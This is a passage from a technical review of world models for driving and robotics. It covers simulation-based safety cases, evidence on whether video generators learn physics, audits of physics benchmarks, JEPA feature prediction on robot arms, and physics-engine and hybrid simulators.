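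The road result agrees with the simulated one but is far too small to confirm it. If the old policy needs help once every 200 km on average, it would still complete 37% of 200 km drives without help. *World Engine* also can't discover types of accident that are missing from the recordings, and its generated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than its cars.

### What a safety case would need

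On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are based on a safety case, and the draft set no single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires virtual, track and road tests, followed by monitoring after launch. Virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. However, no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use, according to Zhang and colleagues.

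The arithmetic of a crash rate shows what evidence is missing. Let f_k be how often situation k occurs per kilometre and p_k the probability that the car crashes in it. Then

crash rate = Σ f_k · p_k

A generated world can help to estimate p_k, the probability of a crash in situation k. It can't supply f_k, the frequency of that situation on real roads, because engineers choose how often it appears in the simulation. The frequencies have to come from recorded driving. Suppose one kind of cut-in happens once every 1,000 km and the simulated car crashes in one out of 10,000 of them. That adds one crash per 10 million km. If simulated drivers leave a little more room than real ones and the true crash rate is one in 1,000 cut-ins, the same situation adds one crash per million km.

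To support p_k, a manufacturer would have to run the same manoeuvres on a test track and in the generated world, then compare when the car began to brake and how close it came to a collision, as well as whether it crashed. It would also need to check that the pedestrian-detection software makes the same mistakes on generated images as on real ones. The results would hold only for the speeds, weather and distances from a recorded path that the comparison covered. A regulator would need the model's exact version, inputs and random noise to reproduce a failure.

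Wayve and Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick, are working on the validation problem in DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the UK government.

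## Whether video models learn physics

Engineers validate a driving simulator by comparing it with the road one manoeuvre at a time. If the video model inside it had learned the laws of motion, a few comparisons would tell them a lot about the manoeuvres they had not tried. Researchers disagree about whether video models learn such laws, partly because they are defending different claims. For a model that continues a film of a thrown ball, the claims are:

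1. The video looks plausible, so a viewer notices nothing wrong.
2. The ball obeys the law of motion in familiar cases. For throws like those in the training videos, its measured path is the one gravity would produce.
3. The ball obeys the law in new cases too, such as throws faster than any in the training videos.
4. What the model has learned helps a robot act, for instance by moving its hand to where the ball will land.

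Viewers' ratings are evidence only about the first claim, because a video can look fine even when the ball falls a fifth too slowly. To test the second, researchers have to measure the ball's path. To test the third, they also have to know what the training videos contained, and to test the fourth, they need a robot.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. Optimists hold that a model must capture how things fall, collide and flow to keep predicting the next frame, much as language models learned a great deal by predicting the next word. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't easily separate causes from coincidences, and that it can make realistic video by reproducing common patterns. Training on recorded actions weakens the sceptics' point but doesn't remove it. GameNGen was trained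 on recorded key presses, yet firing a gun could still make an enemy appear.

### Balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) provided the sceptics' best-known evidence in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. To know exactly what the training data contained, they trained video models from scratch on simple animations from a 2D physics engine. The animations showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball flying sideways and falling. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames and compared them with the true ones.

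The models were almost perfect when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. After training on 3 million videos of constant motion, a 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring software produced on correct video. When the speed or size was outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a larger model did no better.

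Further experiments suggested why. The researchers trained a model only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a medium speed, the generated ball drifted towards one of the two training ranges, which breaks the law of inertia. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model got most medium speeds right. Another model, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction.

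Kang and colleagues call this case-based behaviour, because the model continues a video by imitating the most similar training example. Colour mattered most in determining similarity, followed by size, velocity and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. In a harder set of videos, a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars and bars, fell and collided. The researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal when the training data covered 6 combinations, 18% when it covered 30, and 10% when it covered 60. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so the added variety may not explain all of the improvement. This matters for robots because a new kitchen is mostly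 a new arrangement of ordinary objects moving at ordinary speeds.

Two papers from November 2026 give mixed evidence. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested control over the size, position, rotation and number of simple shapes, and found that the models could go only slightly beyond their training range. They did usually beat a baseline that copies the nearest training value, which counts against pure imitation. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with up to three boxes, and then tested them with four and five. It also tested a line-drawing puzzle on a larger board than any in training. Models that generated each clip all at once solved almost none of these harder puzzles. Models that generated it frame by frame solved 32% to 51%, so they must have learned some rules that transfer. This result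 may not extend to physics, because a puzzle has a few discrete rules, while a quantity such as a ball's speed can take any value.

### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed evidence for the optimists, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, also in November. They further trained six pretrained video models to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The models were Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5, Cosmos 3 Nano, Helios, Kandinsky World Model and SANA-Video 2.0. Before this training, none could produce a normal swing. Each model received a first image and a record of the ceiling's movement, and generated 12 seconds of video. The 5,206 training clips covered 91 earthquake records, 15 buildings, eight lamp shapes and five lengths. The loss was ordinary flow matching, so the models were never given a physical law.

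The lamp's angle θ follows the equation

θ″ + 2ζω · θ′ + ω² · sin θ = −(u″ / L) · cos θ

where u is the ceiling's position, L is the effective length of the pendulum, ω is √(g/L) and ζ is a small damping constant. Each prime stands for one rate of change over time. The researchers broke the resulting motion into three tiers, each subtler than the last, and tested them separately. The third column below gives the size of each effect in the training clips, as squared displacement relative to the swing itself.

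| Tier | What the lamp should do | Share of the motion | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | Swing widely when the shaking is close to its natural frequency | 100% | 6 |
| Arc | Rise at both ends of the swing, because the rod has a fixed length | 5.8% | 5 |
| Lengthening period | Take longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one | 0.74% | 5, given two seconds of motion |

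The third tier is the most telling. School physics treats a pendulum's period as constant, which is nearly true for small swings. More exactly, for a swing that reaches the angle θ₀ (in radians),

T(θ₀) = T₀ · (1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

A pendulum's period is 7.1% longer when it swings out to 60 degrees than when it swings out to 10. For a one-metre pendulum, the period rises from 2.01 to 2.15 seconds, or about three and a half frames per swing. Very few training clips showed the effect clearly, since only 1% of the two-second stretches contained swings beyond 45 degrees.

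A model could pass by copying the rhythm of the two seconds it was given. To rule this out, Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but whose period didn't depend on its width. Most of the lengthening remained, and the small loss faded within six seconds. They also halved, switched or stopped the earthquake's shaking halfway through. Wan2.2 accurately followed 60 of these 63 changes, and SANA followed 27. SANA also failed the arc test. Its trouble may come partly from packing eight video frames into each latent frame, while the others pack four.

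### Why a learned law can fail to appear

When the models instead received a single image of a lamp pulled to one side, only Wan2.2 reproduced the lengthening period, in three of four repeated runs. HunyuanVideo's lamp, released from 60 degrees, hung motionless in mid-air every time. But when the model was given a two-second clip of real swinging that ended in the same position, the lamp swung correctly and its period lengthened as it should.

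So HunyuanVideo had learned the law but couldn't apply it from one picture. The equation needs a starting angle and a starting speed, and a single image shows only the angle. The training clips all began with the lamp at rest, so the model hadn't seen a first frame with the lamp far out to one side and about to fall. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can fail separately at reproducing the law, inferring the state from the picture, and carrying the state forward as the video continues.

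The third ability depends on how much the models' output drifts. The models generate two seconds at a time, starting each stretch from the last two seconds of their own output. When the researchers supplied the true frames instead, the horizontal error after the first stretch fell by between 61% and 76%. When they replaced the history with copies of its last frame, which keeps the lamp's position but removes its motion, the error rose about tenfold.

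The lamp's swing also died away faster when a model kept fewer frames from each stretch before generating again, up to twice as fast with Wan2.2. Developers of real-time systems shorten their chunks to cut latency, and this result suggests they should check whether shorter chunks also change the physics.

### What pretraining contributes

The lamp study also tested effective lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo and Helios always gave the shorter lamps shorter periods than any in training, and the longer lamps longer ones. Wan2.2's typical error in length was at most 6.3%, whereas copying the nearest training lamp would have given an error of 14% to 17%. Wan2.2 also animated a photograph of a real lamp with the right timing, though it had trained only on rendered lamps.

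Li and colleagues then trained two small models on the same clips without a pretrained generator. Their error on the familiar cases was about half of Wan2.2's, and they passed the lengthening test when given two seconds of motion. But in their videos, a lamp released from a wide angle lost its shape, and both models merged three lamps into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training clip. All six pretrained models kept the three lamps apart.

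This partly explains the failures of 2024, because Kang and colleagues had also trained their models from scratch. A model trained only on coloured shapes has little to go on besides the nearest example. The 2024 tests also went further beyond the training data. In one of them the slowest balls moved at 40% of the lowest training speed, a much bigger step than from a lamp of 1.51 metres to one of 1.76. The evidence so far supports the third claim for large pretrained models taking modest steps beyond their training data, and I know of nothing in either study that supports it for larger steps.

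The test is narrow, however. The developers trained and tested each model on the same phenomenon, with a fixed side view, a black background, a resolution of 224 by 160 pixels, and constant gravity and damping. The wide swings were rare in the training clips but not absent. In an extension with a block that rocks on the floor, Wan2.2 timed the start of the rocking well, but the block lost only about 31% of the speed it should have lost when it hit the floor. An impact lasts only a frame or two, whereas a pendulum's law applies throughout every clip.

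Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for physical knowledge inside the network instead of in its output. They ran three video generators backwards, from finished video to noise, on clips of possible and impossible events, and recorded the activations in every layer. Then they trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of those activations, to tell the two kinds of clip apart. With the smallest version of Wan, the probe correctly classified 81% of the clips held back from its training. Probes on the compressed video that enters the transformer did no better than chance, so the information arises within the transformer. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the generator may not use it when producing video.

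### Measuring a throw

Most people use video generators without training them further. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators this way in October. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, from collisions and pendulums to mirrors, magnets and melting ice. Each model received the same starting image and instructions for a task and made four videos of it, 1,280 in all. Software tracked the objects and checked a relationship that should hold at any picture scale.

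One task is a ball thrown at 45 degrees. Its horizontal and vertical speeds are equal at the start, each v/√2, so its greatest height H and its range R are

H = (v/√2)² / (2g) = v² / (4g)

R = 2 · (v/√2)² / g = v² / g

and H/R = 1/4. Both the speed and the strength of gravity cancel out, so the software can measure H and R in pixels. It turns an error e into a mark with

s = 1 / (1 + |e| / a)

where a is 0.1 for this task. If the ball rises 60 pixels and lands 200 pixels away, H/R is 0.30, the error is 0.05 and the mark is 0.67. A second mark combines three checks: steady horizontal speed, steady downward acceleration and a path close to a parabola. Suppose it comes to 0.47. The physics score P is then the average, 57 out of 100.

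A vision-language model also gives each video a consistency score C, based on whether the objects stay recognisable and the event can be measured. The total is 0.15 · C + 0.85 · P, but P counts only if C is at least 80. This throw scores 62 with C at 90, but only 12 with C at 79.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest average over all the tasks, 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. No model scored above 39.01 on the 45-degree throw. All eight scored above 93 on a task in which water settles to the same level in connected vessels. None scored above 15 on a task in which ice with a stone inside it melts, and all of those points came from consistency.

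A generated video of free fall can look right but get the physics wrong. A ball released from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1:3:5 over three equal intervals. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the average total score was only 26.61, including at least 12 points for consistency.

Gao and colleagues tested the software on 480 animations drawn to obey the laws, and the average physics score was 97.5. Generated video is messier, and a low score can also mean that the software failed to track an object. The totals therefore don't measure how often a model breaks a law, and the results for single tasks are more informative than the average.

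### When the benchmark is at fault

Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Motamed and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares generated video with a recording of the real event. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, running each one twice in front of three cameras. A model receives the opening of a recording, as a single image or up to three seconds of video, and generates the next five seconds.

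Three of the four measures compare where and when things move. The simplest divides the area in which both videos show movement by the area in which either does:

IoU = |M_real ∩ M_gen| / |M_real ∪ M_gen|

If the real ball rolls a metre along a table and the generated one stops halfway, the result is about 0.5. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the level of agreement between them counts as 100%. The best model in 2025 scored 29.5%, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

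When a generated video is scored against a recording, any unrelated movement in the recording counts as physics. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found such movement, for instance from the apparatus, in 59 of its 198 reference videos. It also found 69 unclear prompts. One described a tennis ball rolling towards a duck without giving its speed, so no person could have predicted the outcome either. Sora 2 lost points under the original prompts because it moved the camera.

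The audit corrected 57.6% of the samples and changed how the score combines them. Among six models, Wan2.2 fell from first place to third and another model from fourth to last. The rank correlation between the old and new orders (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical) was 0.46, so about 4 of the 15 pairs of models swapped order. Removing the stray movements lowered Wan2.2's score the most, so part of its lead had come from them.

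Starting from a single image, Cosmos 3 Super scored 42.7 on the corrected benchmark, MiniMax H3 scored 39.8 and Wan2.2 scored 32.2, according to *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026). These scores aren't comparable with the 29.5% from 2025 because the scoring changed. With video instead of an image, Cosmos 3 Super rose to 48.0 and Cosmos 3 Nano rose from 37.3 to 46.5. That fits the finding that a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving, although MiniMax H3 scored slightly lower with video.

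Other benchmarks rely on people or AI models to judge whether a video looks right. In Lin, Akbari and colleagues' *PhyGround* (2026), 459 people rated 2,000 videos from eight generators on 13 physical laws. On a scale from 1 to 5, no generator averaged more than 3.28. Ratings were lowest for solid objects in motion and highest for light and reflection.

Lin and colleagues then compared these ratings with those of AI judges, using the relative bias

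|J̄ − H̄| / H̄

where J̄ is the judge's average and H̄ the human average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias was 16.6% and Claude Opus 4.7's was 13.1%. Gemini tended to mark too low and Claude too high. One video showed a teapot turning in front of a mirror. People gave its reflection 4.7, but Gemini gave it 1, on the grounds that the reflected spout pointed the wrong way. Wording mattered as well. Adding specific questions about each law raised Gemini's average for fluids from 1.86 to 3.29, against a human average of 3.57.

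The researchers also trained their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings. This reduced the bias to 3.3%, measured on one generator's videos that they kept out of the judge's training. A small bias can still hide wrong verdicts on individual videos, as average success rates can in generated robot tests.

Human ratings are also an inconsistent standard. In the Last Exam study, two human raters put a pair of videos in the same order 56.6% of the time. The measuring software matched a human rater's ordering on 51.6% of pairs, and a vision-language model did so on 43.4%.

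Prompts can also reveal the outcome a model is supposed to predict. PhyGround's prompts state the expected outcome, such as a ball reaching the edge of a table and falling off, so that raters know what to look for. A model can then draw the fall because the text asks for it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises this problem with the example of a falling apple. A high score on such a prompt is evidence that the fall looks right, but little evidence that the model would have predicted it. Physics-IQ's prompts describe the set-up and leave out the result, so it is the better test of prediction once the recordings have been cleaned.

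### Physics that a robot can use

Only robot trials directly support the fourth claim. Policies that generated a video of the future before acting did far better on unrecorded tasks than policies that didn't, so the video network must contain useful knowledge. Some of it is physics and some is how a task ends, such as what a folded towel looks like, but the trials don't separate the two.

Several kinds of evidence show that world models are weak at simulating contact. They often show a grasp succeeding when the gripper never took hold. The rocking block lost too little speed when it landed, and collisions were among the hardest tasks in the Last Exam. These errors matter most when a robot is trained or tested inside the model, where there are no real images to correct them.

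None of these benchmarks tests whether a higher-scoring model makes a better robot policy, so a good score would not settle the matter. They also leave out quantities that a robot needs. Gravity cancels out of The Last Exam's ratios, so a ball falling with half the normal acceleration would pass the free-fall test. Dropped from one metre, a real ball lands after 0.45 seconds and the slower ball after 0.64. A robot hand that used the video to time its catch would close nearly a fifth of a second too late. To detect this error, a test would have to measure the fall in metres and seconds, which requires an object of known size in the picture and a known frame rate.

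## Predicting abstract features or explicit physics instead of pixels

A robot hand catching a falling ball needs the ball's position and speed. A video generator conveys them by producing about 900,000 pixels per frame, nearly all of which show walls, floor and lighting. Some researchers think a world model should predict abstract features of the next moment instead of pixels. Others simulate the ball with a physics engine, which computes its position and speed from explicit equations.

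### The argument over pixels

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed predicting abstract features instead of pixels, and the survey *World Models* treats his proposal as the main alternative to generative models. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, makes the case for this approach in video. A robot's world model helps it choose actions, and the choice depends on a few facts, such as where the cup is and whether the gripper holds it. Most of what a camera records is irrelevant to these facts, and much of it is unpredictable, like the position of every blade of grass in a field. A network trained to produce pixels is still penalized for getting each blade wrong, so it uses capacity on details that it can't predict and that don't affect the choice of action. A network that predicts learned features can leave out the grass and still represent the path of a moving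 object.

The objection that pixel prediction penalizes a model for failing to guess unpredictable details applies less to current generators. A flow-matching model only has to sample a plausible field of grass, not the true one, and its autoencoder has already discarded some of the fine detail. But it still wastes computing time generating grass at every denoising step. Abstract features, for their part, may omit details that turn out to matter, because training fixes what they keep before anyone knows the robot's job. For example, a faint reflection may be the only sign of a glass door.

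An advantage of predicting video is that people can watch the output. DreamZero's developers traced most of its failures to mistakes in the predicted video, which they could not have done with a list of feature values. Wang and colleagues regard people's inability to read such features as a basic problem for safety-critical uses, and they found no systematic work on translating them into something people can read. Developers can train a separate decoder to turn features back into pictures, but the pictures will contain made-up detail wherever the features left something out. Defenders of video prediction also point to the breadth of internet video, which shows kitchens and hands that nobody recorded on a robot. This is a weaker argument, because V-JEPA 2, which predicts features, trains on internet video too.

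The strongest evidence for predicting pixels comes from robot hardware. GR00T 2, which is built on a video generator, averaged 95% success over 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each. No feature-predicting model described below has a comparable result on real robots.

### Predicting features without collapse

LeCun's design is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. V-JEPA 2 applies it to video as follows.

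1. A program cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and hides many of them.
2. An encoder E turns the visible blocks x into features.
3. A predictor P receives these features and the positions Δ of the hidden blocks, and guesses the features of the hidden blocks.
4. A second encoder Ē processes the complete clip y, and its features for the hidden blocks serve as the correct answers.

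The loss is the absolute difference between the guesses and the answers:

L = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

This loss is zero if the encoders output the same list of numbers for every clip and the predictor outputs that list too, even though the features then contain no information about the video. Researchers call this *collapse*. Pixel prediction avoids it because the targets are recorded pixels, which the model can't change.

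V-JEPA 2 uses two safeguards. The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which means that training never adjusts Ē to make the answers easier. Instead, the weights of Ē follow those of E as a slow moving average:

θ̄ ← m · θ̄ + (1 − m) · θ

with m slightly below 1. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective, so there is little theory to explain when it will fail. Another remedy is to freeze an encoder that somebody has already trained. The answers then can't collapse, but the world model can use only what that encoder happens to record.

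Maes and colleagues instead train the encoder and predictor together and add one term to the loss:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term compares the predicted features ẑ with the actual features z. The second measures how far a batch of features Z departs from a Gaussian distribution. To compute this, the program projects the features onto 1,024 random directions and runs a statistical test on each projection. Collapsed features would form a single spike in every direction and produce a large penalty.

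The resulting model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a model that uses a large frozen image encoder, mainly because it encodes each image in about 200 times fewer tokens. The tests were simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block or moving between two rooms, so they are better evidence that the model trains stably than that it would be useful in a cluttered kitchen.

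### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained encoders of up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of video. For the robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID. The predictor takes the features of the current image, the gripper's position and a proposed movement, and outputs the features of the next image, a quarter of a second later.

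V-JEPA 2-AC has no policy. Someone gives the robot a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into features z_g, and a program searches for the actions a that minimise

‖ P(a; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

where s is the gripper's position and z the features of the current image. The search uses the *cross-entropy method*. The program draws 800 candidate movements from a bell curve, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps the ones that end nearest the goal. It then re-centres the curve on these and repeats the process ten times. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and searches again.

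The team tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. The baseline was Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which the team trained further on all of DROID. Each figure below is the average across the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
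| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

For picking and placing, the robot also received two pictures of intermediate steps, so a person had already done part of the planning. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. When the robot's base is out of view, as it often is, the predictor can't tell which direction in the picture corresponds to a command to move left. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until one worked.

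The V-JEPA 2 paper also reports the same kind of search with an early, 7-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and tried ten times as many candidates. Each prediction therefore took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box.

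This is good evidence that feature prediction greatly reduces the computation needed for search, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because the video model had only a tenth as many candidates. Distillation has also made video generators much faster since then. Even V-JEPA 2-AC would need nearly 5 minutes for the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task, whereas DreamZero makes seven predictions a second.

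### Possible and impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants expect by showing them an impossible event and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model predicts the features of the coming frames, and its "surprise" is the distance between the predicted and actual features. Given two nearly identical videos, one of them impossible, the program picks the one with more surprise as the impossible one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

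V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of synthetic scenes, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts masked pixels and two multimodal language models did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well on objects that vanish behind a screen, but on collisions and solidity it showed no significant gain over untrained networks. The researchers suspect its low frame rate is the cause. For each model and property, they also reported results at the length of video history that gave the best score, which makes all the results look better.

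The 98% score did not carry over to *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test that uses more complex scenes to check whether models recognize that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Most models scored at chance, while people scored 96%. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) reported 52% for a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on 1.7 million hours of material and 54% for a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours. A model they trained on video from cameras worn by three young children scored 50%.

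Neither more video nor video closer to a child's experience helped. Su and colleagues suggest that models may also need a record of the viewer's own actions. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that models can partly solve many physics benchmarks from appearance or general patterns of motion, which may explain some of the earlier success.

### Larger predictors, and touch

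The newest robot result suggests that feature predictors improve steadily with size. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The data came from 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The prediction error L on held-out recordings followed

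L(C) = A · C^(α − γ · ln C) + E

where C is the computation used in training, E is an error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. If γ were zero, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the removable part of the error by the same factor. The γ term lets that factor change as models grow. The fitted curve also predicted the error of models larger than those used to fit it.

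Models with lower error also planned better. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve tasks that require handling objects. On a real Franka arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting and placing objects, and the robot needed only one picture of the goal. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The scaling law describes predictors on only one encoder, and Zholus and colleagues did not get predictable scaling with the older V-JEPA 2 encoder.

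Relying on images alone limits these models, as it does video generators. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) adds touch-related features learned from video of hands and objects and a small amount of tactile data. With the same search settings and controller, its planner grasped and lifted the object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for a planner using V-JEPA 2.1. It succeeded in 18 scenes where the V-JEPA 2.1 planner failed and failed in 2 where that planner succeeded, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

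Predicted features can also support a policy that acts without a search, but the gains so far are uneven. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a world action model on such features and tests it on a simulated humanoid. The model put a can in a drawer in 86% of attempts, compared with 13% for the vision-language-action model GR00T N1.6, but put a potato in a microwave in 38%, compared with 42% for GR00T. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) tests its policy on a real arm, where it and π0.5 each picked up a banana about half the time. Both failed another task, but VLA-JEPA went around the shelf that π0.5 hit.

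### What a physics engine guarantees

A physics engine stores a list of objects with their masses, positions and speeds, and advances them in small steps. In the simplest scheme, with a time step h, an object of mass m under a total force F moves according to

v′ = v + h · F / m

x′ = x + h · v′

F includes gravity, friction and the contact force that stops the object from sinking into the table. Anyone can check these laws, because they are written in the code. A program can read the position x, the speed v and the contact forces at any step. With a fixed random seed and a deterministic mode, the same inputs produce the same run, so if a new policy fails where the old one succeeded, the change in policy caused the failure.

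None of this makes the result true of a real table. A block sliding at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ stops after

d = v² / (2 · μ · g)

An object sliding across a level surface at 0.5 metres per second stops after 4.2 cm if the friction coefficient μ is 0.3 and after 6.4 cm if μ is 0.2. A physics engine that uses one value when the other is correct will make the same error of about 2 cm in every run. The engine also can't simulate phenomena for which no one has written equations.

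Soft objects are hard to simulate for a different reason. The engine can describe a rigid cup's position and motion with 12 numbers. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 15,000, and because it folds onto itself, the program also has to check the points for contact with one another. Newton, an open-source engine, now simulates cloth and cables inside Isaac Lab 3.0, the latest version of NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation. Docca reports that it also handles robot hands with many joints and the way a strawberry deforms under a gripper. In a test in which a robot hand learned from camera images, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as Isaac Lab 2.3 with NVIDIA's older engine, PhysX. Faster simulation doesn't remove the need to set a cable's stiffness correctly.

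### Eight abilities, and six readable systems

Wang and colleagues used traditional simulators as the standard of comparison in their survey. They listed eight abilities and counted how many of 200 papers had each one as a main topic.

| Ability of a traditional simulator | Papers |
|---|---|
| Controllability: users set up and steer the scene precisely | 125 (62.5%) |
| Interaction: an agent can act on anything at any moment | 80 (40%) |
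| Stability: long runs stay consistent and repeatable | 80 (40%) |
| Evaluation: direct access to rewards and correct answers | 51 (25.5%) |
| Diversity: scenes vary in controlled ways | 46 (23%) |
| State feedback: programs can read what is happening | 45 (22.5%) |
| Asset construction: objects that people can edit separately | 38 (19%) |
| Physics engine: motion follows stated laws | 34 (17%) |

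These percentages measure research attention, not how well the models perform. The survey acknowledges this, but one of its summary figures labels the three most-studied abilities as strengths. That label is misleading for stability, because the survey attributes the high count to a consensus that drift is the biggest engineering obstacle.

The audit of which outputs programs can read is stronger evidence because it records features of particular systems. Of the 163 papers that present a working model, 87 support closed-loop interaction, 65 output the state of the robot, car or camera, 45 output sensor data beyond ordinary images, such as depth, and 20 provide a reward or an end-of-task signal.

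The six systems that let a program look up objects or physical parameters while the model runs are Playable Environments, TrafficBots, PIN-WM, GigaWorld-0, VectorWorld and OrbiSim. Depth maps did not qualify, because a program would still have to work out which pixels show a given object, such as a cup. Predicted features did not qualify either, so JEPA models, like video generators, don't allow such lookups, even though searching with them takes less computation.

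### Combining the parts

Several groups now use separate components to model motion and appearance, as the Programmable World Model does for games. Wang and colleagues describe the first three systems below.

| Hybrid | Explicit or predictive part | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| OrbiSim | A physics core computes positions, speeds and contacts | A diffusion model draws the images |
| PhysBridge | An ordinary engine computes a rough picture and how each part of it moves | A video model makes it realistic in four denoising steps |
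| PIN-WM | Equations for rigid bodies constrain the prediction | Training estimates mass, friction and elasticity from images |
| Physical Registry | A frozen JEPA model forecasts features of the future | A video generator produces the frames |

OrbiSim's core is *differentiable*, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in an action or a friction value would change the outcome. Developers can use this to improve a policy directly. PIN-WM addresses the problem of an incorrect friction coefficient (μ) by inferring the value from camera recordings. For example, a block that leaves the gripper at 0.5 metres per second and slides 6.4 cm before stopping must have a friction coefficient of about 0.2. Both systems still depend on someone having written the right equations.

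*World Models Need a Physical Registry* adds predicted features to a video generator, without using physics equations. From a single image, the JEPA model forecasts these features for seven later moments. The generator takes them as extra tokens and updates them alongside the video tokens, and training pushes them towards the features of what actually happened. The Physical Registry added only 0.45% to the parameters of Cosmos 3 Nano and raised its score on Physics-IQ Verified from 37.3 to 43.6 when generating from a single image. Cosmos 3 Super, a model four times the size, scored 42.7.

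In a separate comparison, the researchers tried other ways of feeding the same JEPA model into a generator. Aligning the video tokens with JEPA features added 0.5 points, and the registry added 9.9. All versions were trained on the centre camera's view of the benchmark's experiments and tested on the left and right views, so this larger gain is for new camera angles on events already seen in training.

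A small network converts the extra tokens into JEPA features, which helps the program choose the best of ten partly generated videos, but physical quantities such as a cup's weight can't be read directly from the tokens. Wang and colleagues warn that pixel error, distance between features and success at a task are measured on different scales, and that training on their sum can make them conflict. With the registry, physics scores on a second benchmark rose for all four generators tested, but two of them became worse at following instructions.
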